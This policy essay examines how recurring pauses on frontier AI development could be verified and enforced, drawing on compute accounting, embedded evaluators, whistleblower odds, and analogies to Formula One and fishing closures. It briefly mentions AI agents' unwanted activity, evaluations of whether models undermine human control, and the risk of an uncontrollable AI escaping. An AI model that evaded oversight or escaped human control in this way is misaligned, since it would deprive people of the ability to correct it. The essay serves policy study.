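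Other critics distrust Anthropic's motives. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation for its own benefit. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the charge because most small competitors would be exempt. Anthropic would still have helped to write the rules for its closest rivals. But, as with Sunday closing laws, a rule may be worthwhile even if some of its supporters profit from it.

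In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform rather than pauses, because they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

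Resilience would help even if a pause failed or a developer ignored it. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would be harder to attack, whichever company had built the AI. But resilience offers less protection against the danger that most worries Häggström, an AI that nobody can stop. Governments could pursue both resilience and a pause, and a waiting period would give institutions slightly longer to prepare. The wait would be 37 days under Anthropic's rule, in Gould and Bostock's estimate, or 126 days under a 60-day law, which is too short to rebuild many institutions.

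## Checking whether an AI developer has paused

If Anthropic broke its 14-day wait, its customers and rivals would probably not notice. Other kinds of AI pause would be much easier to check.

### What an outsider could see

A ban on releasing a model before a set date is the simplest pause to check, because a company releases a model by offering it to customers, and any of them can see whether the ban has held. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had halted releases. Anyone who found a new frontier model from Anthropic on general sale would know that the halt had ended. Partial releases are harder to detect, because a company may give access to a few partners who have agreed to keep quiet.

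A ban on frontier training is harder to check because the chips used for training can also run existing models for customers. Training occupies thousands of chips for months, and satellites can photograph the data centres that house them, but a busy data centre is not evidence of a breach. Checking the ban therefore requires finding out what the chips are computing.

A ban on using the newest model in AI research is the hardest to check. The model is already running inside the company, and staff may use it for safety work. Outsiders would see no difference if a researcher asked it to speed up a training program instead of testing it for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before the public sees it, so the release date doesn't show when that use began.

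A waiting period is more like Chile's hake ban than China's summer fishing ban, because it lets the company keep operating and forbids one use of one product.

### Accounting for compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of large-scale AI work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer really did the work it declared, and that it did no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

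Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer declares 5 million for serving customers, 1.8 million for safety research and 0.4 million of idle time. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that they produce the recorded results, and use power readings to judge whether the total is plausible. If the readings are accurate only to within 5%, inspectors could miss 360,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips working all month. That is probably too few to train a frontier model, but it may be plenty for researchers who only want to use one. Checking declared computing use is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on training than to enforcing a waiting period.

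Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some could start almost at once, while others exist mainly as designs.

| Instrument | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has computed | Some features are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Designed, with technical and security problems to solve |
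| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Designed, but needs new sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
| Protected reports from staff | Any breach that employees know about | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Already in use in voluntary reviews |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, among other things | Long used to monitor arms agreements |

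Baker and colleagues think any one of these could verify compliance if governments developed it fully. But they expect a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until engineers have made substantial progress. They also warn that inspectors could leak trade secrets or gain too much power.

A year later, the AI Futures Project was still calling for rapid work on such hardware. It considers the hardware necessary mainly for an international agreement, because a government is far more able than a company to tamper with equipment. The group expects auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough for a purely American rule. If so, Congress could impose a waiting period before the new chips are ready, but a treaty with China would probably need them.

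### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has gained more access to AI companies over time. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

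METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Records like these could help show whether a company had kept a pause.

The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

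Such secrecy might matter less for a pause, because an evaluator could announce that a company had kept the rule, broken it, or provided too little access to tell, without revealing how the company trains its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on verdicts alone, because outsiders need to see the evidence to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She also finds companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify. Her argument is strongest for questions that nobody has a settled way to measure, such as whether a model might escape human control. It is simpler to check whether staff used a certain model for AI research in a certain fortnight, provided everyone agrees on what counts as AI research.

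OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Neither team's task includes checking a pause, so both would need a new mandate.

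They would also need more access. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

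By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. These restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders know about the limits partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work publicly. An evaluator without that right might have to publish a reassuring report that left out what it had not been allowed to examine.

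To check that a developer has observed a waiting period, evaluators would need to see records of how staff used the new model and be free to question anyone. They should also vary the timing of their checks, since Chile's fish sellers adapted to predictable visits.

All these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic notes in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that AI developers have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR accepted no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models. But a company that can choose its evaluators and end their access still has influence over them. A legal right of entry, like the one Amodei wants Congress to create, would reduce that influence.

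### Employees who report breaches

Employees may learn of a breach long before an evaluator does. Baker and colleagues consider protected reporting simple and ready to use, but think its effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a breach and how loyal those people are.

If 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If only five know, it is 10%. If better protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that at least one of the five reports would rise to 41%. These calculations assume people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another.

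The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce its limits on compute, if the penalties were harsh. That may be true while research needs large teams. As AI models take over more of the work, fewer people will need to know what a company is doing, and records of the models' activity will become more important.

### Which model is "significantly" more capable

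Even an evaluator with full access needs to know which models the rule covers, and neither Anthropic's own rule nor Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" includes a numerical threshold.

Adding a number would help, but companies and evaluators could still disagree about how to calculate it. For example, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Bot Mutiny reports.

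A dispute of this kind arose over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing a threshold had triggered a pause, Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

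One solution is to make every new version wait unless an independent evaluator agrees that the change is trivial. The company would then have to justify an exemption, and a regulator would not have to prove that the model was significantly better. This would also make the wait more effective. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he generously assumed that it applied to every incremental improvement.

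### When training ends

A model usually goes through pretraining, then reinforcement learning, and often further adjustments. Suppose a company finishes pretraining on 1 March and reinforcement learning on 1 May, then makes a small update on 20 May. A 14-day wait after training could end on 15 March, 15 May or 3 June, depending on which step counts as the end of training.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's wording, as Häggström quotes it, covers a model that is still in training. The wait applies to the 14 days "after training", but researchers can use a model before its training ends. A clearer rule would forbid the company to use a model in capability research from the start of its training until the wait is over. The fingerprint that annawang's proposal requires would provide a dated record of each version, so an auditor would not have to rely on the company's account of when training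 ended.

### Safety research or capability research

Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its wait, so someone has to decide which projects qualify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but also more useful to customers and better at assisting with research.

The two versions of the wait could treat such a project differently. Anthropic's rule forbids research "aimed at" improving future models, so a researcher aiming for safety could go ahead. Amodei's proposed law would forbid using the model to enhance future frontier models, and could cover the same project if it had that effect. Aims are harder to check, because a computer log shows what a researcher asked for but not always why.

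The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research because it expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects companies to understand that research better than any regulator can. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would improve a company's models enough to earn it $30 million if the method stayed secret. If rivals get the method too, the company might earn only $5 million, so it has no commercial reason to disguise the project as safety research. Auditors then mainly have to check whether the company has published everything it should.

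The group also suggests combining this requirement with its nine-month rule. Companies would publish results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any progress in capabilities became public.

Publication could speed up every developer, including those outside the rule, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing evidence from METR's assessment. Some security work would also be dangerous to publish, such as a description of an unrepaired weakness. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors instead judge whether work is really about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. That would bring back the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, but perhaps only for a few sensitive projects.

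### Formula One's summer shutdown

Formula One has had a compulsory summer shutdown since 2009. Each team must stop work on its cars for 14 consecutive days, usually in August, and must tell the sport's governing body, the FIA, which dates it has chosen. During the shutdown, nobody may design or make parts for the car, run a wind tunnel or simulate airflow on a computer. The ban also covers consultants and subcontractors. Teams can get permission to repair cars damaged in the previous race, and departments such as marketing and finance can keep working.

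The FIA limits aerodynamic research during the rest of the year too. It counts wind tunnel runs and measures computing by multiplying the number of processor cores by their running time and clock speed. Teams report their use, and the FIA can inspect the teams. Under the scale introduced in 2022, the champions receive 70% of a standard allowance, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for the team in tenth.

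The FIA does not seem to have publicly punished any team for working through the shutdown. Teams may be complying, because a busy factory would be conspicuous and hundreds of employees would have to give up their holidays. But there may also have been breaches that nobody detected.

The limits on simulation are a closer match for an AI waiting period, because they restrict computing that rivals cannot see while the rest of the factory keeps working. They show that fierce competitors can accept having to report their computing use in detail. But an AI inspector would have a harder job, since the same chips may serve customers and run experiments on the same day.

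In May 2013 Mercedes broke a related rule, a ban on testing during the season, by spending three days testing tyres for Pirelli with its current car. Red Bull and Ferrari protested within about ten days, and a tribunal reprimanded Mercedes and excluded it from a later test. Ferrari had also tested for Pirelli, but with its 2011 car. The ban applied to cars that "substantially" met the rules for the current, previous or following year, and the FIA took no action against Ferrari. The word "substantially" is as vague as "significantly", but tying it to particular years made the ban easier to apply. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule has a similar advantage, because a model's age is easier to establish than its relative ability.

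In October 2022 the FIA, which governs Formula One, fined Red Bull $7 million for exceeding its 2021 spending limit and cut the team's aerodynamic testing allowance by 10% for a year. A regulator could similarly punish an AI company for breaking a pause by making its next one longer, which a rich company would find harder to dismiss than a fine. But the FIA imposed its penalty ten months after Red Bull's driver, Max Verstappen, won the 2021 championship, and he kept the title. An AI company could train several new models in ten months, so its evaluators would need to find a breach within days or weeks.

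## Whether AI developers would keep to a recurring pause

Even if evaluators could find a breach within days, a developer might still think it worth committing, because it would make progress that it would lose by waiting. The more a waiting period delays progress, the more tempting it is to break.

### What each wait costs

Research continues with the old model during a wait of *w* days, so the developer loses only *w*(1 − *s*₀/*s*) days of progress at the new speed. Here *s*₀ and *s* are the factors by which the old and new models speed up research. The table gives the loss per model for two pairs of assumed values.

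| Length of wait | Speed-up rises from 1.6 to 2 | Speed-up rises from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 11.2 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 72 days |

The first pair is probably close to conditions in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's work that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and they also consider a factor of 1.2 for May. On those numbers, a company that had to use its May models in November would have worked at about 71% of its actual speed.

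These estimates are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's figure for acceleration from all causes falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. If each new model adds less to research than METR's figures suggest, a wait burdens developers less but also achieves less.

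The second pair describes a much larger jump between models, which could come soon. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait might then set it back 11 days per model instead of three. Developers would therefore find the rule easy to keep while it had little effect, and would be most tempted to break it once it began to matter. If they complied perfectly for a year while losing three days per model, that would be weak evidence that they would accept losing 72 days.

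There is still a case for starting while developers give up little by complying. The AI Futures Project argues that early limits set a precedent and help governments and companies learn how to run stricter ones. Auditors would also have time to find weak points before anyone had much reason to exploit them.

The losses add up over several models, because a later start on one model also delays the next. In Lifland's projections, a 14-day wait throughout this period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone that white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research carried on, though Lifland thinks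 this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting might also save a company time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. If a 14-day wait delayed a company by 2.8 days per model, safety testing during the wait would roughly make up the lost time by preventing one such pause for every four models. If the wait caused a delay of 11.2 days per model, the testing would have to prevent one pause for every model. This comparison is generous to the wait, because some of OpenAI's other research probably continued during the 11 days.

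### Which rivals could overtake

A developer can wait as long as its lead over its rivals without falling behind. Suppose two companies have equal staff and compute, and one is 90 days ahead. The leader waits 90 days before using each new model in research, and its rival doesn't wait. Both then do research with equally capable models, so the leader stops pulling away but keeps its lead. But if the rival is only 14 days behind, it does research with better models than the leader can use and soon overtakes it.

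According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that adopted a 90-day wait alone could easily lose its place. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China by about four to eight months, so a 90-day wait for all of them would probably not let China catch up. The group's own nine-month rule is longer than the estimated lead, so Chinese developers might be able to do research with better models than American companies could use.

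For a short wait, the most pressing problem is competition between American companies, and a domestic law could remove much of it without a treaty. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. Hammond suggests an industry body, with narrow antitrust exemptions, that could enforce coordinated delays.

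### China and the copying of American models

An American pause would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. American developers covered the same ground in four to eight months, so on that estimate China would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of their pace.

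Copying also makes the American lead less secure. Parrack argues that the lead is largely illusory if another state can steal a model or the methods behind it overnight, and that companies are not on course to be able to stop a state from doing so. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security, so on this view a pause could leave the United States with a larger lead than a race would.

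Parrack sees a more durable advantage in compute. The United States has about nine times as much as China. If China devoted half its compute to AI research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own and still have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

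On that estimate, an American company could lose up to 47% of its research speed and still keep pace. It would easily do so in the first case in the table, where research runs 20% slower during a wait. In the second case, where research runs 80% slower, it would fall behind if it spent most of the year waiting. The advantage could shrink if China pooled its compute while American companies kept competing, or if American chip export controls failed.

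Talks between the American and Chinese governments have so far produced much less than a pause. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Each side could use a hotline to warn the other of an accident, but neither would be obliged to slow down. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination on safety while keeping its export controls, and supports three bills aimed at restraining China, according to Mowshowitz. The controls protect the lead that would let the United States pause without being overtaken, but they may also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

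Lifland recommends an immediate American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would not depend on China's consent, but someone would have to decide when the American lead had become too small. Estimates of that lead already range from four months to eight, and companies that wanted to resume would have a reason to favour the lower figure.

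Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects the argument about China to carry less weight. He thinks Congress and the president may soon be willing to restrict AI whatever China does, because the American lead is large enough and the pace of progress is beginning to frighten people. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more pessimistic, even about domestic regulation, but notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. Governments that control parts of that chain could pressure developers who stay outside an agreement.

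### What happens when development resumes

During a pause on training, developers could prepare for its end by generating training data, working out better methods in small experiments, and installing more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company would have about 30% more compute after a three-month pause and 2.8 times as much after a one-year pause.

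Some people who would welcome a worldwide pause worry that a partial one could lead to faster progress and a more intense race between countries once it ended. A government might ban large training runs while researchers kept improving their methods and manufacturers kept making chips. If a new president then lifted the ban, or the public decided that the warnings had been false alarms, developers could use the improved methods and additional chips to progress much faster than before.

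A hypothetical timeline shows how this could leave less time for safety work. Suppose that, without a pause, developers would build the first dangerous models in January 2028 and uncontrollable ones a year later. A pause throughout 2027 delays the first dangerous models to July 2028. But developers can then use the hardware and ideas they have stored, so they build uncontrollable models only eight months later, in March 2029. The pause delays uncontrollable models by two months but cuts the time researchers have to study dangerous models before then from twelve months to eight.

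felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes a similar argument against an absolute pause. Nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come, and a pause that ends before it may leave no more time within it, or even less. The post prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on development that rises at a controlled rate.

A rapid catch-up is not inevitable, however. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that it happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can largely return to its old path. A regulator could avoid a sudden end by lifting the limit gradually. Progress may also not return to its old path, because some work has to happen in order. Researchers cannot study how a model behaves, or learn from its mistakes, before they have trained it.

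The longer a pause lasts, the greater the danger of a surge in AI development afterwards. The AI Futures Project worries that if a long international agreement collapsed, unused compute could make that surge very fast. It has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat modelled on nuclear deterrence. It considers this less important for a domestic pause, because less unused compute would build up.

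Even less work should build up during a waiting period, since the developer can keep training and has to set aside only its newest model. annawang left training out of the proposed rule partly because better methods would otherwise accumulate unused. But a company could still prepare experiments for the new model and start them the day the wait ends.

A developer could also make up for a short pause by working faster. If it trains a new model every 60 days, it can offset a loss of 2.8 days by doing research about 5% faster on the remaining days. To offset a loss of 11.2 days, it would have to work about 23% faster. Growth in compute could probably provide the 5% increase, so if the pause is short, developers may be able to cancel its effect without breaking the rule.

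A limit on research compute would make this harder. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) says the two should ideally be combined, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag brings more of its benefit later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI research itself, by about a year.

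### Who supports slowing down

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for the means to slow automated AI research, not for a pause. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, says he wants a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. In the table's second case, a wait would hold research to twice its old speed, roughly the pace of late 2026. Even some of the letter's supporters might therefore find a long wait too strict by then.

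Others think companies should stop now. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that they face a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the danger is so great that stopping is rational even for one company alone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. His argument corresponds to the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint is the only equilibrium. Developers who shared Irving's view of the danger would need little enforcement to keep to a pause.

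AI developers' record suggests that most do not share it, or do not act on it. In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, reminding them that each company had promised to halt development in certain dangerous circumstances. Anthropic had already dropped its promise in February. OpenAI paused some work, but only for short periods, and Mowshowitz reports that it was not interested in an extended pause. The companies made these promises when the circumstances seemed remote, much as they might now accept a waiting period that delays them by three days.

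Investors have not yet faced a costly pause either. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, its shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, according to The Straits Times. They had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before. The rise may have had nothing to do with the wait, but investors showed no sign of alarm. They might react differently to a rule that delayed the company by months.

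A pause in AI development has an advantage over a fishing closure, because a developer can keep selling access to its existing models while a fishing crew in port catches nothing. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls this suspiciously convenient for a company that already earns billions. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. If enough customers are waiting, it could earn more in the short term than it did before the limit.

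A pause could therefore find unexpected allies among AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and Leicht mentions the cynical explanation that Meta is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Such companies could support a pause out of self-interest, like the bootleggers in Yandle's account of Sunday closing laws. Leicht also argues that slower progress could protect the whole industry from a harsher crackdown, which politicians might impose if AI frightened them enough.

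But income from existing models lasts only while customers have nothing much better to buy, so a company that paused alone could lose its customers within months. Customers may also want better models sooner, although a waiting period would not necessarily delay their access.

Customers would have more reason to object if safety research took compute away from them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this shift. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under milder assumptions, without delaying any new capability. Among the rules tested, cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. If the model is right, much of the benefit could come without a pause, but customers would have less compute. The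 result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, and nobody has been able to measure that speed.

Surveys since 2023 have generally found that many Americans want AI development to slow down. Like the Indonesian fishers who praised closures they no longer had to obey, they give up nothing by saying so. Their support may become firmer if accidents continue. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its AI agents, according to Parrack, so the danger is no longer only theoretical to people outside the industry.

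### After the first costly year

A waiting period most hurts whichever company has just made the largest advance. Suppose one company's new model raises its speed-up from 2 to 10, while a rival's raises it from 2 to 2.5. A 90-day wait sets the first company back 72 days and the second 18. The first would have the stronger reason to lobby against the rule, and with the best model on the market, it would probably have the money and influence to do so.

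Its rivals would have a reason to defend the rule that year, because it would hold back the company they most feared. Their support might not last, since each would hope to make the next large advance itself. Safety staff, outside evaluators and the agency in charge would be steadier defenders, because they believe in the work and some of their jobs would depend on it. Companies that mainly sell access to existing models might join them.

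This coalition looks weaker than the one behind Germany's Sunday closing. A German shop assistant gets a free day every week and notices if an employer takes it away. An AI wait would give the public extra time for safety research, which few people would miss if it disappeared. The AI Futures Project itself expects domestic limits on AI to be fairly short-lived. A law with no expiry date would at least stay in force if Congress were deadlocked, but a temporary majority could still repeal it, or an agency could use its discretion to shorten the wait.

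### Where fish and shops are a poor guide

An AI developer that breaks a pause may do research faster afterwards, because its next model arrives sooner and helps to build the one after that. A poacher who gains a month's catch does not automatically fish faster the next month. If AI research speed doubles every six months, a company 30 days ahead works about 12% faster than an otherwise equal rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company twice as fast. A breach could then bring a lasting victory, and no threat of future retaliation can deter a developer that expects one.

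Forecasts differ on how soon this might happen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. ronbodkin expects AI to improve more slowly at judging whether a laboratory result is useful in the real world, which is hard to check, than at other research skills. In that model, AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything in February 2029, or in June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as the other skills. In the slower case, developers would have longer to establish the habit of waiting before a breach became so valuable.

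The harm from a failed AI pause may also be permanent. The villagers of Kia could close their reef again after harvesting too much, and Poland could rewrite an exemption that supermarkets had abused. If a developer lost control of a superintelligent AI, there might be no later chance to correct the rule or punish the breach. This danger also threatens the developer that breaks the pause, which gives developers a reason to comply that poachers lack. But it will only persuade people who believe in the danger, and a company may be most confident in its own model when it is most eager to use it.

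The benefits of a pause in AI development are also harder to see than those of a fishing closure. Madagascar's fishers saw larger octopuses within months of closing a reef. If an AI pause prevents a disaster, nothing happens, and people who thought the danger was exaggerated will feel that they were right. The closest thing to a visible benefit so far is Anthropic's report, relayed by The Straits Times, that postponing its training helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, or how many the company would have fixed anyway. Supporters of the pause would have better evidence if outside evaluators published an assessment of the most serious problems found each time.
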